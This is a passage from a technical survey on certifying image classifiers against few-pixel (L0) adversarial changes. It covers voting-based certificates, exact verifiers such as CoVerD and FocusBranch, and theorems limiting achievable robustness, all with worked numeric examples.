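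Lee and colleagues showed that knowledge of the base classifier can close this gap when the classifier is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. If each input feature appears at most once in the tree, a change to one branch does not affect the others, so a program can work upwards from the leaves and find the exact worst case for each budget. They applied it to a dataset of molecules, each described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. On average, the exact worst-case probability differed from the general bound by 0.36 for one changed feature and by 0.40 for two, which are very large differences for a probability. Deep networks lack this structure, and voting certificates for them still treat the base classifier as unknown.

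### Keeping the right label among the top few

Some services return several labels for an image instead of one. Jia and colleagues therefore extended ablation to certify that a label stays among the k with the most votes. (Here k is a number of labels, not of visible pixels.)

Let p be the label's vote share and Δ the largest share that the attacker can move, as before. After the attack, the label still has at least p − Δ. To push it out of the top k, the attacker must lift k other labels above it at once, and these labels have to divide the moved votes among themselves. Take the k strongest rivals, and from these the t weakest. Together they can reach at most their present total plus Δ, so at least one of them ends up with no more than 1/t of that sum. The label is safe if, for some t from 1 to k,

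p − Δ > (present total of those t rivals + Δ) / t.

For k = 1 this is the runner-up rule, under which the leader must be ahead by more than 2Δ.

Suppose the correct label for a CIFAR-10 image gets 50% of the vote and its three strongest rivals get 20%, 10% and 5%, with 50 pixels visible in each copy. Guaranteeing first place requires Δ below 0.15, which allows three changed pixels. For a place in the top three, the easiest condition to meet is the one with t = 3, which requires Δ below 0.2875 and allows six changed pixels. The largest possible certificate, given by a unanimous vote, also rises from 13 pixels for first place to 27 for the top three.

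Jia and colleagues call their certificate "almost tight". It is exactly tight for k = 1. For larger k, a better proof could add at most one pixel to the certified radius unless it used some knowledge of the base classifier. If the certified radius is r, then for any attack on r + 2 or more pixels, some base classifier fits the estimated vote shares but its vote drops the label from the top k or leaves it in a tie. The one-pixel uncertainty arises because an exact argument would need a set of copies with precisely the right total probability, and such a set may not exist because copies can't be divided.

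The comparison covers 500 images per dataset and counts whole pixels throughout. The table gives certified accuracies. For random replacement, it shows the result with the best noise setting at each budget.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 33.8% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, original vote estimate | 70.4% | 67.0% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
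| Ablation, improved vote estimate | 74.6% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Ablation, top three labels | 88.6% | 83.8% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 71.2% | 69.2% |

For a single label, the improvement over the original ablation method is two to just over four percentage points. It comes from estimating every label's share of the votes at once instead of only the top label's, since the new formula alone made a negligible difference.

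The top-three figures are much higher, but they guarantee less, since the attacker may still change which label comes first.

### One pixel, one vote

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, divides the pixels into T non-overlapping groups instead of using random copies. It trains a separate small network, or submodel, on each group, and in use each submodel still receives only its own group's pixels. Each submodel casts one vote, and the method outputs the label with the most votes.

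A changed pixel belongs to one group, so it can alter at most one vote. Moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up reduces the gap between them by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, the certified radius is

r = ⌊(a − b − e) / 2⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and e is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose six submodels each see one pixel of the earlier six-pixel image, whose brightnesses are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Each submodel votes "light" if its pixel's brightness exceeds 0.37, about a sixth of the original threshold of 2.2, so all six vote "light". Changing two pixels flips at most two votes, which leaves at least four for "light". The radius is therefore at least 2, the same as for the original classifier and one more than ablation guaranteed with two visible pixels. Changing three pixels can produce a tie. Single pixels are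 enough here only because the original rule was a sum. On real images, a submodel needs enough pixels to recognize something.

For CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd got their largest median radius with 115 submodels, each of which receives eight or nine of the 1,024 pixels. Suppose 60 submodels vote "cat", 33 vote "dog" and 22 vote for other animals. The gap between "cat" and "dog" is 27 votes, so the radius is 13. After 13 votes have moved from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still leads by 47 to 46, and moving one more would put "dog" ahead. "Cat" gets this radius with only 52% of the votes because the remaining votes are split among several classes.

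The choice of groups greatly affects certified accuracy. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, and the most informative ones tend to lie near the centre of the image, so Hammoudeh and Lowd number the pixels and give each submodel every T-th one, which spreads each group evenly over the image. Compared with random groups, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. They also tried overlapping groups, which let each submodel see more pixels. But a changed pixel can then alter several votes, and finding the most damaging set of pixels becomes NP-hard. In their tests, overlapping groups did slightly better than random groups without overlap but often worse than the evenly spread ones.

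The guarantee also covers attacks on the training data. An attacker who alters the same pixel position in every training image and in the test image still affects only one submodel. Ablation and random replacement lack this property because their single base classifier learns from all the pixels.

### A second round of voting

In the CIFAR-10 example, the 22 votes for other animals did nothing to protect "cat". Hammoudeh and Lowd use these votes by adding a run-off, which other researchers had devised for defences against poisoned training data. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every submodel votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

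Suppose 15 of the 22 undecided submodels prefer "cat" to "dog" and 7 prefer "dog". "Cat" wins the run-off by 75 to 40, and the attacker must change 18 votes to reverse the result, compared with 14 under the simple rule. The attacker could instead keep "cat" out of the run-off by making both "dog" and a third label overtake it in the first round. If the third label starts with 12 votes, that takes at least 25 changes. A third label could also replace "dog" in the run-off and beat "cat" there. If "cat" beats every other label by at least as much as it beats "dog", this is no easier, and the certificate rises from 13 pixels to 17.

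The certificate is the smallest radius over all these routes. On the test sets, the run-off raised the median certificate from 11 to 13 pixels for CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 for MNIST, without retraining.

### Fixed patterns with a single network

Training a hundred networks is expensive, and fixed groups do not strictly require it. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, derived a deterministic form of ablation that uses one network. Most of their work concerns attacks that may change some inputs fully and others slightly, at a reduced cost. Their base classifier sees a range for each input value instead of the value itself, and the width of the range varies at random. When partial changes cost as much as full ones, which is the L0 case, only two widths remain. With probability 1/α the range has zero width, so the network sees the exact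 value. Otherwise the range covers everything from 0 to 1, so the network learns nothing about it. (This α is a whole number set by the designer, unrelated to the probability used in random replacement.)

This is ablation with about one value in α left visible. The proof requires each value to be visible in the right fraction of the copies, but the choices for different values need not be independent. The designer can therefore fix α patterns in advance so that each value is visible in exactly one. The network labels the α resulting copies, and r changed values can affect at most r of them, so the average score of any label, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by at most r/α. The certificate is exact because the program evaluates every copy instead of a sample.

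Levine and Feizi report that this version performs somewhat worse than randomized ablation but runs much faster. Part of the loss arises because the attacker can place every change in a different fixed pattern, while several changed pixels often fall in the same random copy and so affect fewer copies overall. On MNIST, 17 patterns of about 46 pixels each are comparable to ablation with 45 visible pixels. Eight changed pixels can reach 8 of the 17 patterns, or 47%, but only 38% of the random copies. Even a unanimous vote therefore gives a certificate of at most 8 pixels for fixed patterns, compared with 11 for ablation.

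Hammoudeh and Lowd's larger medians must therefore have another source. With 115 groups on CIFAR-10, a 13-pixel certificate under the simple voting rule requires a lead of 23 percentage points. Ablation with nine visible pixels would need a lead of about 22 points, so the partition gains nothing from the proof. The medians are probably larger because each submodel can specialize in a fixed set of nine pixels, spread evenly over the image, while ablation trains one network to classify from every possible selection. The run-off adds two pixels to the median.

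### Medians, accuracy and time

The table compares ablation and feature partition aggregation on the two datasets for which both have medians. The first row comes from Levine and Feizi's experiments, and the others come from Hammoudeh and Lowd.

| Method | Year | MNIST median | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, majority rule | 2019 | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
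| Ablation, runner-up rule | 2023 | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
| Partition, set for a median of 10 | 2023 | 10 | 96.1% | 10 | 75.0% |
| Partition, set for the largest median | 2023 | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

The third row is the most informative because it holds the median fixed. At a median of 10 pixels, the partition correctly labels 10 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images than ablation does, and 3 points more of the MNIST images. The medians in the last row are larger, and on MNIST the two extra pixels lower accuracy by nearly 9 points.

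The partition still leads at large budgets, but by less. Against 24 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.6% of the test images with 180 submodels and the run-off, and 38.5% with the simple vote. The better version of ablation certified 37.3%.

The difference in speed is much greater. The partition took 7.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.9 per MNIST image, which made it 743 and 235 times as fast as ablation. It needed only one pass through each of its 115 or 60 small networks, while ablation had to classify 100,000 copies of each image. Training the small networks on a single machine takes about ten times as long as training for ablation, but they can be trained in parallel.

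The amount of training this requires has limited the comparison to small images. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test on ImageNet, and they note that earlier defences against poisoned training data had also avoided the full dataset for the same reason.

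## Exact verification of ordinary networks

A voting certificate applies only to the classifier that labels by vote. A verifier certifies an ordinary network, which takes the whole image as input and labels it once, so the network does not have to be changed. The certificate is also certain, because it does not depend on a random sample. However, verification takes a lot of computing time, because the proof has to follow the effect of the changed pixels through every layer, for every set of pixels the attacker could choose.

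L0 verifiers combine a fast calculation with a search. The calculation takes a large group of permitted images and either proves that they all get the same label or proves nothing. When it proves nothing, the search splits the group into smaller ones and tries again. An exact, or complete, verifier continues until it completes the proof or finds an image with a different label, unless it runs out of time.

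### A linear bound on the margin

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. The label cannot change as long as the margin over every rival stays above zero. A verifier therefore looks for a lower bound on each margin that holds for every permitted image.

This time a small neural network classifies the same six-pixel image. The pixels are numbered 1 to 6 from brightest to dimmest, with brightnesses 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in the bottom row. One neuron adds up the top row and subtracts 1, and another does the same for the bottom row. Each outputs its result if positive and 0 otherwise. The margin of "light" over "dark" is the sum of the two outputs minus 0.5. On the original image the outputs are 1.4 and 0.7, so the margin is 1.6.

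Most networks that verifiers handle use ReLU, which turns negative results into 0. Without ReLU, the margin would be a weighted sum of the pixels, and sorting the pixels by how much each could lower the margin would give the exact answer. The verifier gets a weighted sum again by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it. With a budget of two pixels, this takes four steps.

1. Find the range of each neuron before ReLU. The first neuron stands at 1.4. Blackening pixels 1 and 2 lowers it to −0.3, and whitening pixels 2 and 3 raises it to 1.9. The second neuron ranges from −0.5 to 1.6.
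2. Choose a line below each ReLU. The output of a ReLU is never less than its input, so the input itself can serve as the line. (A neuron that counts against the predicted class would need a line above the ReLU instead.)
3. Substitute the lines into the margin. It is at least (top row − 1) + (bottom row − 1) − 0.5, which equals the total brightness minus 2.5.
4. Find the lowest value of this expression over the permitted images. It starts at 1.6, and each pixel can lower it by at most that pixel's brightness. The two largest contributions are 0.9 and 0.8, so the bound is 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1.

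For one pixel, the bound is 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, which proves a radius of 1. For two pixels, the bound is not above zero, so it does not prove a radius of 2.

In fact, changing any two pixels leaves the label the same. The most damaging pairs are pixels 1 and 4 and pixels 1 and 5, which each leave a margin of 0.1. Blackening pixels 1 and 2 leaves 0.2, because the output of the first neuron stops at 0 although its input falls to −0.3. The straight line continues below 0, so the bound includes a further drop of 0.3 that cannot happen. Blackening pixels 1, 2 and 4 changes the label, so the minimal adversarial perturbation is 3 pixels.

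The last step works in the same way for any linear function g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_V x_V + b. If w_i is positive, the attacker lowers g most by blackening pixel i, which takes off w_i x_i. If w_i is negative, whitening the pixel takes off |w_i|(1 − x_i). Call this amount c_i. Then

minimum of g over the L0 ball = g(x) − (sum of the ε largest c_i),

where ε is the budget and the L0 ball is the set of images that differ from x in at most ε pixels. For a colour image, c_i adds up what the three channels of pixel i can contribute.

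The verifier repeats these steps for each layer of a deep network, using the ranges from one layer to determine the lines for the next. If a range is too wide, the next lines fit badly and produce even wider ranges.

### The convex hull of the permitted images

The standard tools need a convex set of inputs, and the L0 ball is not convex. But a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The sum of the ε largest contributions is therefore exact for the hull too, and no convex set containing the permitted images could give a better bound from the same linear function. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derived the hull's shape.

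An image with two pixels, of brightness 0.9 and 0.8, can be drawn as the point (0.9, 0.8) in a square with sides of length 1, which contains every possible pair of brightnesses. With a budget of one pixel, the permitted images form a cross centred on that point, with arms that reach the four sides of the square. The bounding box of the cross is the whole square, and its convex hull is the lopsided diamond formed by joining the ends of neighbouring arms.

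The diamond contains the images whose pixel changes add up to at most 1, where each change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For example, darkening the first pixel from 0.9 to 0.45 counts as one half, and so does brightening it from 0.9 to 0.95. The diamond is a stretched version of an ordinary L1 ball, which limits the sum of the changes themselves and has four equal arms.

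With a budget of two, the fractions may add up to 2. The diamond doubles in size and extends beyond the square, so it includes invalid points, such as those where the first pixel has a brightness of −0.9. Both pixels may now change freely, so the convex hull should be the whole square, and cutting the diamond off at the square's edges leaves exactly that. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that, for any number of pixels and any budget, the convex hull is the part of the stretched L1 shape that lies inside the bounding box.

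For 784 pixels and a budget of five, the hull has less than 10⁻¹³⁰⁰ of the box's volume by their formula. The stretched L1 shape has almost the same volume as the hull, but its bound can be much weaker. A point in that shape can use the whole budget on one pixel, far outside the legal range, so the bound subtracts ε times the largest contribution. In the six-pixel example, it subtracts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 instead of 1.7. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen let the attacker choose among at most 200 given pixels, this bound proved less than even the box's bound did for budgets above four.

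Earlier verifiers used the sum of the largest contributions for single-channel images with values from 0 to 1. The newer work extends this bound to colour images and any range of pixel values, and tests how much it can prove without search. The table covers the first 100 test images for each network, with one pixel allowed to change. An exact verifier determined how many images are truly robust.

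| Dataset | Network | Correctly labelled | Robust to one pixel | Proved by the bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, adversarially trained | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST | Medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST | Large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
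| Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional, adversarially trained | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The bound fails to certify any of the 219 robust images in the last three rows. The sum of the largest contributions is exact, so the looseness must come from the straight lines that replace the ReLUs. A verifier splits the problem by pixels because those lines fit better when fewer pixels can change and the ranges in step 1 are narrower.

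### Testing every set of pixels

The most direct way to split the problem is to treat each possible set of changed pixels separately. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) does this, starting with t = 1 and tightening lower and upper bounds on the minimal perturbation.

1. For every set of t pixels, the program tries a grid of brightness values and records the values that lower the network's confidence in its label the most.
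2. If even the most damaging of these changes leaves the label alone, the lower bound rises to t. If the label changes, the largest safe number of pixels is t − 1 and the search is over.
3. For the upper bound, the program applies the recorded changes one after another, most damaging first, until the label changes. It then removes the changes that turn out to be unnecessary.
4. It raises t by one and repeats.

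The user can stop at any time and still have both bounds. Ruan and colleagues ran the scheme up to t = 3 on 5,300 MNIST images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. For one difficult image, the upper bound started at 27 pixels, and moving from t = 1 to t = 2 cut the reported uncertainty from 26 pixels to 1. The midpoint between the bounds averaged 1.97 pixels over the test images after the first round, which took less than a tenth of a second per image, and 2.1 pixels after the last.

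On full-size MNIST images, they stopped at t = 2. There are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels from 784, compared with 1.2 million from 196, and even a grid of ten values per pixel would give a thousand combinations for each choice of pixels.

The guarantee also depends on a known limit on how fast the network's output can change (a Lipschitz constant), which Ruan and colleagues assume because a harmful brightness could lie between two grid points. With this limit, the lowest confidence on the grid is close to the true lowest confidence, and the error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. The lower bound is proven only if the grid is fine enough for that error not to matter. Linear bounds cover every brightness in the range, so they leave no gaps.

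### Covering many sets at once

If no change to a given set of 50 pixels can alter the label, then no change to any five of them can either. One proof for a set of 50 pixels therefore covers 2,118,760 sets of five. Calzone, an L0 verifier from 2023, uses this fact. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) explains how Calzone works and presents a faster successor, CoVerD.

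Calzone takes its blocks from a covering design, a collection of blocks of k items chosen so that every set of t items lies inside at least one block. For the six-pixel image and a budget of two, three blocks of four are enough: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Each of the 15 pairs of pixels lies inside at least one of these blocks, so three successful proofs would replace 15 separate ones.

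For each block, Calzone lets the pixels inside it take any value, holds the rest fixed, and passes the resulting box to GPUPoly, a program that uses graphics cards to compute linear bounds. If GPUPoly cannot verify the block, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks and tries those. If a block of exactly t pixels still cannot be verified, Calzone encodes the problem as an integer program, with a binary variable for whether each undecided ReLU is on or off. A solver then searches for values of these variables and the pixels that change the label.

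In the toy network, the linear bound cannot certify the pair {1, 2}, because it again gives −0.1. The integer program splits the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is off, its output is 0 and the margin is 0.2. If it is on, its output is at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the label cannot change and the pair is safe. This method is exact, but the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron.

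Larger blocks cover more pixel sets, but their proofs fail more often. With 784 pixels and a budget of five, there are 2.4 trillion sets to cover, which requires at least 1.15 million blocks of 50 pixels. Blocks of 80 could reduce this to about 100,000, but many of them might need splitting. Calzone tests 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 to measure how often GPUPoly succeeds and how long it takes. It then uses these measurements to calculate the sequence of block sizes with the shortest expected total time.

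Small covering designs are hard to find, and for most sizes nobody knows the smallest one. The designs that Calzone uses have 4 times as many blocks as the best general lower bound for a budget of four pixels, and 8.4 times as many for a budget of five. With a budget of five, Calzone often fails to finish within five hours.

Finite geometry provides much smaller designs. The best-known example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines with three points each. Any two points lie on exactly one line, so the lines are blocks that cover every pair without repetition:

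{1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5, 7}, {2, 5, 6}, {1, 4, 6}, {2, 4, 7}, {3, 6, 7}.

Such designs exist only for particular numbers of points and block sizes, and no useful one matches an image of 784 or 1,024 pixels. Even when the number of points is right, the blocks may be far too large. For 364 points and a budget of five, the only suitable design has blocks of 121 points, a third of the total.

CoVerD starts from a geometry with too many points and deletes the surplus ones from every block. Deleting point 7 from the Fano plane gives a design for six pixels:

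{1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5}, {2, 5, 6}, {1, 4, 6}, {2, 4}, {3, 6}.

Every pair still lies in exactly one block, but the blocks now differ in size. Making them equal can add many blocks, and a verifier doesn't need equal sizes. Small blocks are easier to prove, so the verifier can leave them alone and split a large block only if its proof fails. The resulting designs are smaller than the lower bound for equal blocks, by 8% for a budget of four and 15% for five.

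A full design can be too large for a computer's memory. CoVerD therefore uses formulas for the mean and variance of block sizes to compare candidate designs without building them, then generates the chosen design's blocks as it goes. On robust images it was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone on average for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also finished some six-pixel proofs, which Calzone does not attempt, within 42 minutes.

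Both programs still do unnecessary work on each block, because they let all its pixels change at once although the attacker can change only t of them. In the toy example, the block {1, 4, 6} can lose 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0 if all three pixels change, so the bound is −0.4. With only two changes it can lose 1.5, and the bound is 0.1. Four of the seven blocks above fail under the box, but only {1, 2, 3} fails when the bound counts only the two largest contributions.

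Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made this replacement in CoVerD. On its hardest benchmarks (the largest budget previously attempted for each network), the change made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. They ran each test three times with different random seeds, on eight graphics cards and with a limit of five hours per image. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes. The speedup comes mostly from using larger blocks, because the tighter bound succeeds on them more often and the program therefore needs fewer blocks.

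### Fixing some of the changed pixels

Every block in these designs has to contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, drops this requirement. It divides the L0 ball into nodes, each with a focus set S and a level l. A node contains the permitted images in which at most ε − l of the changed pixels lie outside S. If the attacker changes all ε pixels, at least l of them must lie inside S. At level ε, no changed pixels may lie outside S, and the node is the same as a CoVerD block with the tighter bound.

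The verifier again computes a node's lower bound by adding up contributions. It takes the l largest within S, then the ε − l largest among all remaining pixels. Having to take l pixels from S may force it to include some with small contributions, so the bound can be better than the one for the whole ball.

FocusBranch has two ways to split a node whose bound is not above zero.

- If S has more than l pixels, it covers S with smaller focus sets and keeps the level. The smaller sets form a covering design in which every l pixels of S appear together somewhere.
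- If S has exactly l pixels, it adds one more pixel to S and raises the level by one. It does this for every pixel outside S, and each choice gives a new node.

The toy network with a budget of two needs both. Suppose the search starts at level 1 with all six pixels in the focus set. This node contains every permitted image, so its bound is again −0.1. FocusBranch splits the focus set into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, still at level 1.

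For {4, 5, 6}, one change must be in the dim bottom row, where the largest contribution is 0.6. The other can be anywhere, and the largest remaining contribution is 0.9. The bound is 1.6 − (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.1, which is above zero. This calculation settles the 12 of 15 pairs that include at least one bottom-row pixel.

The bound for {1, 2, 3} is −0.1, and splitting it into single pixels does not help, because their bounds are −0.1, −0.1 and 0. FocusBranch then raises the level and adds a second pixel to each. It can skip every pair that includes pixel 4, 5 or 6, because a node it has already proved safe contains that pair. Of the three remaining pairs, {2, 3} has a bound of 0.1 and is safe. FocusBranch cannot split {1, 2} and {1, 3} again because they are at the highest level, so it passes them to an integer program, which proves them safe.

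The savings are much larger on a real image. With 784 pixels and a budget of five, proving a level-1 node with a single focus pixel settles about 15.5 billion sets at once. But a node at a low level leaves the attacker more freedom, so its proof is more likely to fail. FocusBranch samples nodes at every level, estimates how often their proofs succeed and how long they take, and begins at the level with the shortest predicted time. (Small timing differences can change this plan from one run to the next.)

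Both ways of splitting increase the number of images verified. On one fully connected network, the full program verified 61 of 70 candidate images against changes to up to five pixels. It verified 56 when it always started at the highest level, and 49 when it started at level 0 and only added pixels.

FocusBranch called the integer program for only 7.4% of the images it verified. On the fully connected networks, integer programming alone verified 1,245 cases, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. Integer programming alone verified none on the convolutional networks.

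### Results at five pixels

Deng and colleagues compared three verifiers at an L0 radius of five pixels on eleven networks, nine for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST, using 100 images for each. The table gives the number of proofs.

| Networks | Candidates | CoVerD | CoVerD with the tighter bound | FocusBranch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 421 | 1 | 179 | 367 |
| Five convolutional | 319 | 99 | 196 | 274 |
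| All eleven | 740 | 100 | 375 | 641 |

FocusBranch verified 641 of 740 candidates, or 86.6%. A candidate is an image that the network labels correctly and for which no attack within the budget is known. To find attacks, Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, and also used every counterexample that any of the verifiers had produced. Counting only candidates is sensible for comparing verifiers, because no verifier can prove a false statement. Certified accuracy, however, is measured over all 1,100 images, including those that the networks mislabel and those with a known attack. FocusBranch proved 58% of these robust to five changed pixels. Another 9% are undecided, and the remaining third have either a wrong label or a known attack.

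The time limit was 30 minutes per image, whereas CoVerD's developers had allowed five hours. The older programs would probably have verified more images with more time, so the counts of 100 and 375 reflect the programs' speed more than the limits of what they can prove.

Some of FocusBranch's lead also comes from processing many nodes in one batch on graphics cards, which the improved CoVerD cannot do. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at five and six pixels (three for the two hardest networks) on a single card with no parallel work. FocusBranch then verified 432 images and the improved CoVerD 352. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch verified 292 images to CoVerD's 197 and was 5.5 times as fast on images that both verified. On convolutional networks, it verified slightly fewer, 140 to 155.

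The two kinds of network may differ because each early neuron in a convolutional network depends on a small patch of the image. If even one changed pixel can be anywhere, the bound for that neuron has to allow for it being at the most influential spot in the patch, which makes the bound nearly as loose as if all the pixels were free. Low levels are therefore of little use, and FocusBranch almost always starts at the highest level, where it does the same calculations as the improved CoVerD. Its large advantage on convolutional networks in the main comparison comes mainly from batching.

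### Where the proofs run out

Exact verification against three or four changed pixels is now nearly routine on small networks. FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the candidates at three pixels and 98.8% at four, but only 57% at six. The decline is much steeper on some networks than on others. The table shows the share verified for six networks.

| Network | Neurons | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
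|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained against L0 changes | 384 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 69% | 22% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 100% | 90% | 59% | 9% |

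The remaining candidates are undecided because the program ran out of time. The number of neurons does not explain the pattern, since the fully connected network with 1,000 neurons is much harder to verify than the convolutional one with 3,604. Training matters because how well the straight lines fit depends on the weights. Half of the 641 proofs at five pixels come from five networks that Deng and colleagues had trained against L0 changes, partly because such networks are easier to verify.

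The largest network in the study has 34,688 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten MNIST images, with a budget of three pixels and a time limit of one hour. Nine of the images were candidates, and FocusBranch verified eight of them in an average of 13 minutes.

CIFAR-10 is harder still, because changing three pixels in a colour image changes nine values, and the bounds are so loose that the verifier depends heavily on integer programming. The test again covered ten images at three pixels, with a network of 4,852 neurons. The network classified nine images correctly, five of those had no known attack, and FocusBranch verified four of those five. Ten images are too few to reliably estimate how often a proof would succeed on CIFAR-10 in general. Deng and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet, where the images have 64 times as many pixels as MNIST's and the usual networks are far larger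 than any in their study.

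## How large an L0 guarantee can be

The largest median certificates from voting cover 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, and exact verifiers start running out of time at five or six pixels. These numbers could be small because the methods are weak, or because no classifier could do much better. Several theorems address the second possibility. The most general one concerns the set of all possible images, almost all of which look like static, so it doesn't rule out much larger certificates on handwritten digits and photographs.

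### A limit for every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit on L0 robustness that holds for any classifier, however it was trained. An image is robust to k changes if changing up to k of its pixels never changes the classifier's label. For images with d pixels and any c > 0, if a class contains at most half of all possible images, the fraction of its images that are robust to c√d + 2 changes is less than 2e^(−2c²). At most one class can contain more than half.

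A black-and-white image the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and √784 = 28, so fewer than half of the images in the class can withstand 25 changes. The share is below 27% for 30 changes, below 2.2% for 44, and below 0.07% for 58. The limit grows with the width of the image rather than its area. Fewer than half of the images can withstand 28 changes for CIFAR-10 (3% of the pixels) or 188 for ImageNet (under 0.4%).

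The proof treats the set of all images as a network of points.

1. Connect two images if they differ in exactly one pixel. The L0 distance between any two images is then the number of steps between them.
2. Let C be the class and R the part of it that withstands k changes. Every image within k steps of R must also belong to C, or some image in R would not withstand k changes.
3. An isoperimetric theorem gives the least amount by which a set must grow when it takes in its surroundings. For k = c√d + 2, R and its surroundings together contain more than e^(2c²)/2 times as many images as R alone.
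4. All of these images fit inside C, so R makes up less than 2e^(−2c²) of C.

L. H. Harper showed that, among sets of black-and-white images of a given size, a ball has the smallest boundary, just as a disc does among shapes of a given area in the plane. One such ball is the set of all images with fewer than 392 white pixels out of 784. A random image has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so most images in this set are close to its edge. About half of them withstand 9 pixel changes, and only 7% withstand 25. No class of this size can do better, so the true limit for a typical image is about 9, which the general formula overestimates.

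Dai and Gifford use a similar classifier, which adds up all the brightnesses, to show that a limit that applied to every classifier could not grow much more slowly than √d as the image gets larger.

### Why the limit says little about digits

The theorem gives every possible image equal weight. Almost all the images a classifier labels "seven" are static, and real sevens are a negligible fraction of them, so the real sevens could all be among the 0.07% that withstand 58 changes.

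In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) show how robust such exceptional images can be. Their classifier stores one black-and-white template for each of m classes and returns the class whose template matches the image at the most pixels. Any two randomly chosen templates disagree at about half the pixels. For ten classes and 784 pixels, there is a set of templates in which every pair disagrees at 332 pixels or more.

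An image identical to its template therefore matches it on at least 332 more pixels than it matches any other template. Flipping one pixel reduces this lead by at most 2, because the image loses one match with its own template and may gain one with another. Up to 165 flips therefore cannot change the classification. For an image of d pixels, the guarantee is d/4 − √(2d ln m)/2 flips, which is nearly a quarter of the pixels when the image is large.

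An image 100 flips away from its template still keeps its label after any 65 more. Each template has more than 10¹²⁸ images within that distance, but these images make up less than 10⁻¹⁰⁷ of all possible images. A class can therefore contain a vast number of very robust images without contradicting Dai and Gifford's theorem. The templates look like static, so the construction does not show that digits can be equally robust. Balkanski and colleagues guarantee much less for an image drawn at random. With a classifier that counts white pixels, changing the label takes an average of at least √d/8, or 3.5, flips.

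An earlier theorem, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), weights images by how likely they are to occur, but it gives no information when the data occupy a small part of image space. The set of possible images is treated as a cube with volume 1. As Pal and colleagues restate the theorem for L0, an image drawn from a class is either misclassified or vulnerable to ε pixel changes with a probability of at least 1 − βe^(−ε²/d), where d is the number of pixels and β is twice the highest density of the class. If the class fits into a region of volume v, its highest density is at least 1/v. For 784 pixels and 25 changes, the theorem gives no information about any class that fits into 90% of the cube. For 50 changes, the same is true of any class that fits into 8%.

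### About one pixel per class

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) raise a similar objection to arguments from volume, which is that natural images might lie far from any class boundary. They argue instead from the structure of the network, and conclude that changing about m + 1 inputs is enough to fool a network with m classes.

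A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Near any image, each class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights change only where a neuron switches on or off. One method for turning a 7 into a 3 has four steps.

1. Take any image of a 3 and record how the ten scores change along the straight line from the 7 to the 3.
2. Choose ten pixels of the 7 and freeze all the others. Ten pixels now control ten scores, so ten linear equations give the pixel changes that move the scores along the recorded path.
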